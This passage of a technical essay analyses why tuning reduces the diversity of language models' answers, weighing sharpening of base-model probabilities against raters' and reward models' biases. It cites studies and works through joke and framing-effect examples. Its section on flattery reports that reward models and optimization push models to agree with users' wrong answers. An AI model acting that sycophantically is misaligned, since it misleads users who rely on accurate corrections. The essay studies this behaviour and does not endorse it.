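A reward model's random errors have the same effect. The noise in Zhang and colleagues' formula cancels, but real errors can differ between answers to the same prompt. Suppose the four coffee jokes are equally funny, but the reward model happens to score joke C 0.3 too high. With a β of 0.1, that error multiplies C's odds by about 20, and the tuned model tells joke C 83% of the time.

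This is mode collapse but not sharpening, because C was only the third most likely joke. It can occur even if raters share no bias. Over many prompts, such errors would favour likely answers on some and unlikely answers on others, so they could explain why a model repeats itself but not why it repeats clichés.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward for good answers that are unlikely under the reference model, by just enough to make all good answers equally probable. In the typicality formula, this means setting α to −β, which makes γ zero. They report more varied output with no loss of quality. The correction would flatten the distribution of good answers whether the imbalance came from raters or from the base model, so its success doesn't show which was the source.

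*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the opposite claim, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the ideal solution gives a probability above zero to every answer the reference model could produce. The premise is correct, but it guarantees very little diversity. If a model's probabilities for four jokes are raised to the tenth power, it can still tell all four, but it gives two users the same joke 90% of the time.

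### How training can favour the likelier of two equal answers

So far we have assumed that training reaches its ideal solution, but the path it takes can also reduce diversity. In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers, and training reinforces the ones that score better than the model's average. The model samples likely answers more often, so training reinforces them more often.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this in a simplified setting where the model chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and there is no KL penalty. They show that the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes i and j changes at the rate

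d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Here *p* is an outcome's current probability and *a* is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's average reward. If two jokes have the same positive advantage, the more likely one has the larger product *pa*, so its probability rises more. That increase makes its next update larger.

To see how far this goes, suppose that the model tells a good joke only half the time and otherwise gives a useless answer. The good jokes all earn a reward of 1 and the useless answer earns 0. Applying the equation to the four jokes gives these proportions among the good ones:

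| Useless answers remaining | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D | Chance that two good jokes are the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

The reward is the same for every good joke, yet joke A comes to dominate as the useless answers disappear. The result closely resembles sharpening, because the jokes keep their order and the most likely one gains probability. It is not exactly sharpening, because no single power fits all the ratios. When 1% of answers are useless, the ratio of A to D matches a power of about 2, while the ratio of A to B matches a power of about 3.6.

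Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and say that it does not depend on unequal rewards, but it does require the model to still give some worse answers. If all of its answers were equally good, every advantage would be zero and nothing would change. Collapse also slows greatly as the worse answers become rare, so training may end long before it is complete. A KL penalty would restore the original proportions of equally good answers, but only if training lasted long enough.

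They tested the idea on a grid with several equally rewarding regions. A model trained with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, put most of its probability on one region. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome had come up, the model covered all the regions. On the two-dimensional grid, its distance from the intended distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the drop was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

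*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies rewards that are 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. As β approaches zero, the ideal solution is the base model with its invalid answers removed and the relative probabilities of the valid ones unchanged. A real model may be unable to represent that solution. It can easily memorise one valid answer, because it only has to learn which token comes next at each step, but spreading probability correctly over all valid answers requires coordinating the choices at every step.

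His demonstration uses sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which are valid if the first digit equals the last. The model he trains has access only to the previous digit, so it chooses the third without access to the first. With a β of 0.2, 97% of its output consists of 000, 111 and 222, since copying the previous digit each time guarantees a valid sequence. With a β of 0.1, 97% of its output is 000, and it rarely produces any of the other eight valid sequences.

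The winning sequences here are those the model can produce reliably, which need not be those the base model favoured, so this is also a loss of diversity without true sharpening. Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction, and a language model has a far better memory than his toy model. But he also finds collapse at low β in a version of the toy model that can see all the earlier digits, even though that version could have reached the ideal solution.

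Olmo 3 can help test these theories because its reinforcement learning uses a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. If collapse happened quickly, the RL-Zero models should have lost much of their diversity, but they kept 93% of it. They also learned little. On a set of school mathematics problems, they answered between 50% and 61% correctly, compared with 56% for the base model. Training that hardly changes a model's success rate has little opportunity to change its diversity. On the same problems, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct line's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's, with no rater choosing between answers. The effect therefore exists in real models, but its size varies greatly with the task and the starting point.

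### What a reward model may bring from pretraining

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, built theirs from the same architectures as the models they were tuning, and changed only the final part so that it outputs a score. Raters' choices then adjust the scores, but those choices cover a tiny fraction of possible answers. For the rest, a reward model could still rely on what it learned from predicting text, including which words are common.

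Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that ten open reward models, built on versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, overvalued frequent tokens. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma.

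A reward model that adds even a small bonus for likely text affects training in the same way as raters who prefer typical text. Tuning could therefore produce true sharpening even with unbiased raters, provided that the bonus follows the log-likelihood of whole answers.

The evidence does not yet show that tuned models would sharpen if raters had no bias toward typical text. The ten models had all learned from preference data, so their bias toward frequent words could have come from raters. Training reward models from different base models on identical ratings would help to show whether the bias comes from the raters or the base models, as would testing a reward model before and after it is trained on ratings.

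A word can also be frequent in English without being a typical answer. "The" is one of the most common words in English but a very unlikely answer to the question. Some rare words did extremely well. The smallest Gemma reward model ranked "felicity" second, behind "LOVE", and "sonder" close to the top. Christian and colleagues also found large differences between reward models with similar training, so the strength of any inherited preference may depend on the model.

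Finally, this route requires a separate reward model, which DPO does not use. A reward model's inherited bias toward common words therefore cannot explain the 23 points that the Instruct line lost at the DPO stage.

### Does Verbalized Sampling identify the cause?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse in diversity to raters' preference for typical text. As a remedy, they propose Verbalized Sampling, which prompts a model for several answers with their probabilities. In their poem experiment, the fully tuned Llama model retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity with this prompt, compared with about 24% with an ordinary prompt.

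This is good evidence that the model could still write the missing poems after tuning, though ordinary requests seldom produced them. The result also qualifies Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at the time of use cannot fix lost diversity on their own, because they based it on only one such change, suppressing the Think models' reasoning.

We can infer much less from the recovery about why the poems went missing. According to Zhang and colleagues, a request for one joke produces the most typical joke, whereas a request for a set of jokes with probabilities produces something closer to the range learned in pretraining. That explanation works equally well if instruction tuning, a reward model's random errors or the dynamics of reinforcement learning, rather than raters' bias, made one joke dominant. Asking for a list also discourages repetition, because the model conditions each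 joke on those it has already written.

The size of the recovery also weakens it as evidence of rater bias. Recovering 66.8% of the base model's diversity corresponds to a score of about 30% on Zhang and colleagues' diversity scale for poems. The instruction-tuned model scored only 20.8% with an ordinary prompt, so Verbalized Sampling restored more diversity than preference optimization had removed. At least part of its benefit must therefore come from something other than undoing the effect of raters' comparisons.

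A more informative test would measure whether the method helps most where raters most strongly prefer typical text. If it helped just as much on a model that had never gone through preference optimization, its success would not be evidence about raters.

### How much is left for the raters to explain?

If raters' preference for typical text affects models through comparisons between answers, its effect should appear during preference optimization. The table shows diversity before and after that stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

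| Model | Before preference optimization | After | Fraction removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (poems) | 46% | 24% | 48% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (15 tasks) | 62% | 39% | 37% |
| Olmo 3 Think (15 tasks) | 38% | 34% | 11% |

Instruction tuning causes the largest share of the total loss of diversity, while preference optimization accounts for 29% in the Llama poems and 35% in the Instruct line. But preference optimization runs after instruction tuning, so it has less diversity to remove. In the poems, it removed nearly half of the remaining diversity, about the same fraction as instruction tuning had removed before it. The Think line's small loss may likewise mean only that little diversity was left to lose. We cannot say which stage has the stronger effect without a model that goes through preference optimization first.

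We also can't assume that raters' preference for typical text caused all of the loss at this stage, because Olmo 3's preference data did not come from human raters choosing between answers. The Think line used pairs made by Delta Learning, which takes the preferred answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. The Instruct line added pairs judged by a GPT model. The data could still have rewarded typicality, since the stronger model's answers may have been more typical and the GPT judge may have favored typical text. But human raters' preference for familiar text was not necessary for DPO to remove more than a third of the remaining diversity.

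Of the other causes, narrow instruction data has the best evidence. It can account for more than half of the total loss in all three models, although how much of that is true sharpening is unknown. Reinforcement learning can account for anything from almost nothing to a large loss on a single task. No one has measured how much reward models' random errors and inherited preferences contribute. Human typicality preference can account for at most the loss during preference optimization, and part of that loss comes from the removal of bad answers, the amplification of small differences in reward and raters' other biases.

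## Which rater biases sharpen a model, and which push it elsewhere?

Besides typical text, raters who compare two answers may prefer length, bullet points, agreement or a confident tone, and a reward model learns all of these preferences from the same choices. Such a bias sharpens a model if it favours answers that the model already tends to give.

### Adding other biases to the reward

The reward that Zhang and colleagues use has one bias, the typicality preference. To include others, add a term for each:

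r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

Each f is a feature of the answer, such as its length in words, or a number that is 1 if the answer contains a list and 0 if it doesn't. Each w is the reward that raters add per unit of that feature, with quality held fixed. (The formula leaves out noise, which cancels as before.) The ideal solution then gains one factor for each bias:

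π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · e^(r_true/β) · e^(w₁f₁/β) · e^(w₂f₂/β) · …

Only the typicality preference changes the exponent γ. The other biases multiply an answer's probability by an amount that depends on its features. The ratio w/β, called the tilt, sets the strength of this effect. If β is 0.1 and raters choose joke D over an equally good joke 57 times in 100, the tilt towards D is 3.

Biases can also work against each other. Joke A starts four times as likely as joke D, so without a typicality preference, D overtakes A at a tilt of about 1.4. If α equals β, D overtakes A only at about 2.8. A typicality preference therefore partly protects a model from biases towards unusual answers.

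### When does a bias reduce variety?

Entropy, a standard measure of variety, is the average surprisal of a model's answers under its own probabilities. It is 1.28 nats for the four jokes. It would be 1.39 if all four were equally likely and zero if the model told only one.

The following rule is a new derivation, though it stays close to published results. From the definitions of entropy and KL divergence, any model π satisfies

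H(π) = −E_π[log π_ref] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average surprisal of the model's answers under the reference model, and the second is its drift from the reference model. Suppose all answers are equally good and raters have one bias, with feature f and tilt t. If t is small, e^(tf) is roughly 1 + tf, so each answer's probability changes from π_ref to about π_ref · (1 + t(f − f̄)), where f̄ is the average of f over the reference model's answers. The average of log π_ref then rises by t · Cov(f, log π_ref). The drift grows only with the square of t, so for a small tilt we can ignore it:

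change in entropy ≈ −t · Cov(f, log π_ref)

If the reference model's likelier answers tend to have more of the feature, the covariance is positive and a bias towards the feature lowers entropy. If likelier answers tend to have less of it, a small bias towards it raises entropy.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the more general result that weak optimization changes a behaviour in proportion to its covariance with the reward. *No Free Lunch* (2025) and *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) give a similar rule for the entropy change in one step of reinforcement learning. *No Free Lunch* applies it to a reward equal to the average log-likelihood per token and concludes that entropy falls. This holds for answers of equal length. But in the earlier example of a 5-token joke and a 12-token joke, the less likely joke had the higher average, so this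 reward would raise entropy at first.

Real training runs follow such rules only loosely. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared predicted and measured changes in entropy from step to step and found mostly weak correlations. It suggests that this is because the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than the one developers use. The rule above describes the ideal solution, so it is more useful for predicting which way a bias pushes a model than for tracking a training run.

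For the four jokes, a small bonus for one joke lowers entropy if that joke's probability is above about 0.28 and raises it otherwise. Bonuses for A or B therefore reduce variety, while small bonuses for C or D increase it.

| Bias | Tilt | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.28 |
| Typicality preference | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 1.18 |
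| Bonus for A | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1.17 |
| Bonus for D | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 1.33 |
| Bonus for D | 3 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

A small bonus for D makes the model more varied. Entropy peaks at 1.36 nats when the tilt is about 1.1, then falls to slightly below its starting value by a tilt of 2. At a tilt of 3, D is the new mode, and the model has lost more variety than in either of the rows where the bias favoured likely jokes.

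Lost diversity is therefore weak evidence of sharpening. An unchanged order of answers is better evidence, because sharpening preserves the order, but it isn't proof. The bonus for A also preserves the order, but it leaves B exactly three times as likely as D, whereas sharpening would have increased that ratio. A full test would plot the tuned model's log-probabilities against the reference model's and check whether equally good answers fall on a straight line with a slope above 1.

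### A bias unrelated to typicality

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested how known biases affect a model by simulating annotators who had them. They took pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and signed each answer with a first name that suggested both a gender and a race. The 60 simulated annotators, on average, favoured names associated with women and names associated with Black people. Each bias gave the favoured answer an advantage of about 1.0 on the Bradley–Terry scale, enough to win about 73 of 100 comparisons with an otherwise equal answer.

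The reference models signed with each group of names about half the time. After DPO, the models used the favoured names 96–99% of the time, a much stronger preference than the simulated annotators had.

Sharpening could not have produced this result, because raising two equal probabilities to any power leaves them equal. One reference model, based on Llama, used the women's names 46.5% of the time, so sharpening would have made them rarer. Instead, their share rose to 97%. This bias is nearly unrelated to typicality, since the favoured names were neither much more nor much less likely than the others. The covariance is therefore close to zero, so a small tilt would barely change the entropy, but a strong one removes nearly all the variety in the choice.

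Ferrara and colleagues' method, Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), adds a term for the raters' bias when it predicts their votes. The model learns less from a comparison if that bias already explains why an answer won, and more if the answer won despite the bias. The bias term is kept outside the language model, so a preference that the term accounts for does not affect the model's answers.

The table gives results for the planted biases and for two biases of real annotators. These results come from the simplest version of the method, which assigns all annotators the same bias.

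| Favoured feature | Model | Reference | After DPO | After BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's names (planted) | Qwen, 0.5B | 50% | 96% | 55% |
| Women's names (planted) | Llama, 8B | 47% | 97% | 49% |
| Black-associated names (planted) | Qwen, 0.5B | 52% | 99% | 61% |
| Black-associated names (planted) | Llama, 8B | 52% | 99% | 56% |
| Length (real) | Qwen, 0.5B | 289 tokens | 385 tokens | 341 tokens |
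| Length (real) | Llama, 8B | 310 tokens | 378 tokens | 344 tokens |
| Markdown formatting (real) | Qwen, 0.5B | 58% | 62% | 59% |
| Markdown formatting (real) | Llama, 8B | 56% | 57% | 54% |

### Length and formatting

The real annotators come from MultiPref, one of the few public preference datasets that identify who made each judgment. It has 227 annotators, and Ferrara and colleagues used 30,847 of their judgments. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. Answers with Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text, beat plain ones about as often.

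Although the preferences for length and formatting were equally strong in the ratings, DPO made answers 22–33% longer but hardly changed how often they used Markdown. The models had still learned the formatting preference. The reward implied by each model's probabilities predicted annotators' choices nearly 7 percentage points better when the answers differed in formatting than when they didn't. A bias in the ratings can therefore change which answers a model scores highly without changing its own answers much.

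Correcting one bias can strengthen another. An existing length correction, used at its published strength, cut the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens but raised its use of Markdown to 70%, above the rate after ordinary DPO.

Length also had the largest effect in Chen, Zheng and Zhu's *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026). They analysed 29,347 ratings in PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found that people scored similar answers inconsistently. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for which model wrote it. A one-standard-deviation increase in lists and headings added 1.9 points, while the same increase in language typical of refusals and AI disclaimers lowered the score by 2.1.

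Participants may have preferred longer answers partly because they thought them better, since they also found them more informative. The effect of length was only 1.8 points when they compared two answers from the same model. That comparison is more relevant to preference optimization, where training shifts probability among a model's own answers. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight.

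Longer answers can be more or less typical than shorter ones, depending on how likelihood is measured. They generally have a lower total log-likelihood, so a small bias towards length raises the entropy of whole texts. But their average log-likelihood per token may be higher.

The rise in entropy may not look like variety to a reader, because a model can produce a huge number of different texts by telling the same coffee joke with more and more padding. If we count all versions of a joke as one answer, a preference for length matters only when some jokes take longer to tell than others.

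Suppose each answer is either plain or formatted. By the covariance rule, a small preference for formatted answers reduces variety in formatting if the reference model already formats more than half its answers, and increases it otherwise. The reference models for MultiPref used Markdown 58% and 56% of the time, so this preference slightly favors their typical answers. It might favor atypical answers under a base model, which was trained on a great deal of ordinary prose and probably uses lists less often. There appears to be no published measurement of how raters' preference for lists relates to log-likelihood under either kind of model.

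Raters' dislike of refusals probably pushes an instruction-tuned model away from its typical text, because such models often refuse in stock phrases. If so, this bias removes some repetition. The evidence that raters prefer a confident tone is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people overestimated how factual assertive answers were, but phrases expressing caution had almost no effect on the ratings in PRISM.

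### Flattery, jargon and vagueness

Features of an answer usually change together, because a longer answer may also contain more lists or technical terms. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to vary one feature at a time. They had a language model rewrite an answer to increase its length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then had that version rewritten to remove the added feature, so that they could compare two rewrites rather than a rewrite and an original.

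For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. The 39.4% figure may be somewhat too high, because the measure counts a tie among the human judges as a vote for the version without the added feature.

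Reward models disagreed with people most about jargon and vagueness, more than half the time. Across the five features, the amount of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36). The weights w in a learned reward can thus differ from the raters' own, or even have the opposite sign. A bias in a tuned model is therefore weak evidence that its raters had the same bias.

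The reward models' training data may have contributed. In those data, an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time, and an answer with a structured layout beat one without it 65.5% of the time. A reward model could learn to value jargon from the small imbalance in its favor, even if people don't like jargon for its own sake.

Jargon probably makes text less typical. One rewritten answer refers to "hemodynamic homeostasis" where the original mentioned healthy blood pressure, a far more common phrase. Vagueness probably makes text more typical, because broad claims, such as that exercise "supports health", are easy to predict. These are only guesses, but researchers could check them with little compute by calculating the log-likelihood of both versions in each pair under a base model.

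Flattery is harder to classify because what counts as flattering depends on the user. Shapira and colleagues studied prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, for example by saying they think it is correct but aren't sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user received a higher average reward.

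This difference in reward predicted how the model's behaviour would change. Shapira and colleagues generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers produced more agreement on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and more corrections on the others. They also show that a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make strong optimization increase agreement, even if corrections score higher on average.

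A bias towards agreement therefore favours typical answers on prompts where the reference model already agrees with the user most of the time, and atypical answers where the model usually corrects the user. It may reduce the variety of answers to each prompt while making answers differ more between users, because two people with opposite opinions would each be told they are right.

Researchers have measured how a preference for English relates to likelihood, but in language models acting as judges rather than in people. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked models to choose between an English answer and one in another language. Most favoured English when the question was in English. In one judge, preference for an answer correlated at −0.3 to −0.4 with its perplexity, a measure that rises with average surprisal. But at the same difference in perplexity, the judge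 still leaned towards an English answer over a Chinese one, so the bias only partly follows typicality.

### Errors of reasoning

Some biases lead raters to prefer a wrong answer. In a well-known example, people read about Linda, who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most judge her more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

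*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reduce the effect of such errors on training. A language model estimates the probability that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the reward model learns less from choices that are likely to be biased. The adjustment applies to each choice rather than to the whole question, so the reward model can still learn from a rater who avoids the bias.

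The main test covered 29 kinds of cognitive bias and used simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. The untuned model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Ordinary tuning on the simulated ratings reduced this to 1.8%, while tuning with the adjustment raised it to 67.6%. The method worked only where the judging model could detect the bias. For the four kinds of bias on which the judging model's accuracy was below 55%, the method improved on ordinary tuning by at most 1 percentage point.

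The fall to 1.8% is hard to explain by sharpening. Sharpening would make the model more likely to give the answer the untuned model already favoured, which would improve results on questions the untuned model usually got right. It could produce a score of 1.8% only if the untuned model had favoured a wrong answer on almost every question.

Horter and colleagues simulated the ratings, so their experiment does not show how often real raters make these errors or whether the errors correlate with typicality. Many people may write down an intuitive mistake, in which case a base model might already assign it a high probability, but nobody seems to have measured this for raters' actual mistakes.

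### Preferences that name no content

The preferences for length, lists, English and particular names are content-specific, meaning we can describe what they favour without mentioning a language model. A typicality preference is content-neutral because it favours whatever text has high probability under the base model.

Suppose a second base model reverses the probabilities of the four jokes, so that D is the most likely and A the least. Raters who like joke D will push both models towards D. Raters who like whichever joke is most typical of each model's output will push the first model towards A and the second towards D. A typicality preference can therefore explain why a model repeats itself, but which joke it repeats depends on the base model. If Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all tell the joke about the mugged coffee, it may be because they learned from similar text.

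A typicality preference also differs under the covariance rule because the feature it rewards is log π_ref itself. The covariance of log π_ref with itself is its variance, which is never negative. So if the reference model and the base model are the same, the preference lowers entropy on every prompt where equally good answers differ in probability. It does so at any strength, without the initial rise in variety that a bonus for joke D produces.

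Flattery lies in between, since it takes its content from the user's prompt rather than favouring a particular opinion. Reward models' preferences can also depend on the base model they were built on. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that they rank that model's answers slightly higher than other reward models do, so changing the base model would change which answers they favour.

A typicality preference is hard to spot because it isn't tied to any particular content. Horter and colleagues' method relies on a judge that can recognise a biased choice, but someone who picks the more familiar of two equally funny jokes has made no visible error. BA-DPO could be more suitable because developers can specify any feature they can calculate for each answer, including log-likelihood under a base model. No one appears to have tried using log-likelihood this way, but if the bias term absorbed the whole typicality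 preference, γ would return to 1.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes can show how raters' biases differ, but not the bias that all raters share, because a shared bias looks the same in the votes as a real difference in quality. The same limit would apply here. Developers could find out which raters like conventional text more than others do, but to measure the preference that raters share, they would need an independent measure of quality or some raters whom they know to be unbiased.

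## Does typicality preference remove the choice between the two accounts?

Raters' preference for typical text does not settle the dispute between the two accounts. If raters reward whatever was already likely under the base model, the transfer of their bias and the sharpening of the base model are the same event, and both accounts describe it. But the two descriptions match only under certain conditions, and even where they match, we still need to know which of a tuned model's biases the base model already had and which came from the raters.

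### The case for a single account

In the formula that Zhang and colleagues derive, ideal tuning changes the log-odds between two equally good answers by α/β times their log-odds in the base model. The change would be zero if raters had no typicality preference (α = 0) or if the base model gave both answers the same probability. Because the formula multiplies the raters' preference by the base model's log-odds, the change can't be divided into a share from the raters and a share from the base model.

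Research on language models as judges has similarly explained two apparent biases as one. Model judges tend to prefer their own writing, which looked like a separate bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite 2024 work by Wataoka and co-authors, who traced it to a preference for text that the judge can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

Zhang and colleagues make a weaker claim about tuning. They present the typicality preference as one pervasive cause of mode collapse, and say it worsens the effects of the algorithmic causes but does not replace them.

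### When the two descriptions match

The accounts coincide only for answers of equal quality. If one joke is funnier than another, tuning also moves probability towards the funnier one, and that part of the change is neither sharpening nor rater bias.

For tuning to pass a bias from raters into the model, the raters' preference for typical text must also be a bias. If they favour likelier answers only because those answers are better, tuning still sharpens the model but passes no bias into it. Votes alone cannot show why raters favour likelier answers, and Ferrara and colleagues describe deciding how much of a shared preference to count as quality as a normative decision.

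Finally, raters and the base model must agree about what is typical. Raters cannot see the base model's probabilities. They respond to what they find familiar, and that does not depend on which model developers are tuning. If they find joke A the most familiar, their ratings sharpen a model that already gave A the highest probability, but may add variety to the outputs of a model that gave A the lowest.

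A person's typicality preference is therefore a liking for particular jokes. It sharpens a model only to the extent that the model's likely text is familiar to the raters. Likely text and familiar text should often overlap, because models are trained on much of the same material that people read, but people and models agree only loosely even when predicting the next word.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how the order of answers can change. They counted the names of US states in a collection of pretraining text, and in their chart New York is the most common, followed by California, Washington, Texas and Florida. When they asked a tuned model to name a state, it said California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8% and Ohio 0.2%. Pure sharpening of the counts would have made New York the most common answer. However, the counts are only a rough guide to a base model's answers, because New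 York and Washington are also cities.

### Amplifying a bias and creating one

When answers are equally good and raters agree with the base model about what is typical, a preference for typical text can strengthen a bias the base model already has but, like any sharpening, cannot create a new bias or reverse an existing one.

The framing effect, in which people often choose differently when the same options are worded as gains or as losses, is a useful test case. In the classic version, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One plan saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the sure plan. When the first plan is described instead as one in which 400 people will die for certain, most people choose the gamble. Both plans save 200 people on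 average, so we can treat them as equally good.

The table shows how often four imaginary base models choose the sure plan under each wording, before and after sharpening with an exponent of 3. The HelpSteer estimate implies an exponent of about 3 for a three-token answer when β is 0.1.

| Base model's pattern | Before: gain wording | Before: loss wording | Gap | After: gain wording | After: loss wording | Gap |
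|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect across the halfway point | 60% | 45% | 15 | 77% | 35% | 42 |
| No framing effect | 60% | 60% | 0 | 77% | 77% | 0 |
| Reversed framing effect | 45% | 60% | −15 | 35% | 77% | −42 |
| Framing effect on one side of halfway | 80% | 65% | 15 | 98% | 86% | 12 |

In the first row, the framing effect nearly triples, although every rater might personally choose the same plan under both wordings. The raters only gave slightly higher scores to the answer that sounded more natural after each question. In the last row, the gap shrinks because the sure plan was the more likely answer under both wordings, and sharpening pushes both figures towards 100%. The gap in log-odds still triples. A researcher who counted only choices would therefore find that sharpening strengthens some biases and hides others.

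Raters who are susceptible to framing can give the tuned model a framing effect that the base model lacks. Suppose the base model has no framing effect and the raters have no typicality preference, but they favour the sure plan 55 times in 100 under the gain wording and the gamble 55 times in 100 under the loss wording. With a β of 0.1, the ideal tuned model chooses the sure plan 92% of the time under the gain wording and 17% under the loss wording. The simulated raters of Horter and colleagues, who picked the biased answer three times in four, had a preference more than five times as strong.

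These cases are less distinct than the arithmetic implies. Someone who scores the sure plan higher because it sounds natural after the gain wording has still let the wording affect the score. But the cases need different fixes. If raters fall for the frame, developers need to give them better instructions or correct their ratings for that bias. If raters only amplify the frame, their own decisions would contain no such bias to correct, and developers would have to change the base model or remove the reward for likely text.

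Given the typicality preference, we have to check, for each bias in a tuned model, whether the base model already had it, instead of choosing between sharpening and rater bias as a general explanation.

### Do base models already have the biases?

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tests language models for several cognitive biases before and after tuning. One test, for the certainty effect, compares two choices. The first is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000, and the second is between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four, but people tend to switch from the certain prize to the larger one. Another test measures belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable.

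The bias score is the share of questions on which a model gives the target answer when the biasing element is present, minus the share when it is absent. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the strongest possible bias in the human direction.

| Model | Tuning | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
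| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and RLHF | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | None | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral | None | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instructions | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct became more biased through instruction tuning alone, so the increase did not require comparisons by raters. The jump in the certainty effect from DaVinci-002 to DaVinci-003 could reflect raters who prefer certain prizes, but OpenAI has not published the exact differences between its models. Results were mixed for a third bias, in which adding an inferior option changes people's choice between two others.

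A base model that ignores the content of a question scores zero, so scores near zero don't show that tuning created these biases. In the test with the extra option, DaVinci almost always chose whichever option came last. When Itzhak and colleagues showed the base version of Mistral some unrelated example questions in the same format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the score of Mistral-Instruct without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low. In Mistral's case, at least, tuning may have revealed a bias that the base model already had.

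These scores also cannot measure sharpening, because they count only the answer that each model ranks highest, and sharpening never changes which answer that is. Something else must have raised them, such as the model learning to respond to the question. The comparison is not exact, because Itzhak and colleagues corrected only the base models' probabilities for answers that are likely whatever the question. Researchers would have to compare the probabilities of both options before and after tuning to detect amplification. The 2023 paper did not establish whether the biases came from pretraining, tuning or both.

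### Exchanging the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated that question experimentally in two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, across 32 cognitive biases, including framing.

They first checked how much of a model's bias is due to chance. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, which are set by a number called a seed. They tuned each model three times on the same data with different seeds. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did, and some biases were strong with one seed and near zero with another. Averages over the three seeds were steadier, and they correlated with the scores of the original, fully tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

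Next, they swapped the instruction data. OLMo's developers had used Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5's had used Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model on each dataset with three seeds, making twelve models, and described each by its list of 32 bias scores. Models that shared a dataset should have had similar lists if the instruction data caused the biases, whereas the lists should have been similar among models with the same base model if pretraining caused them.

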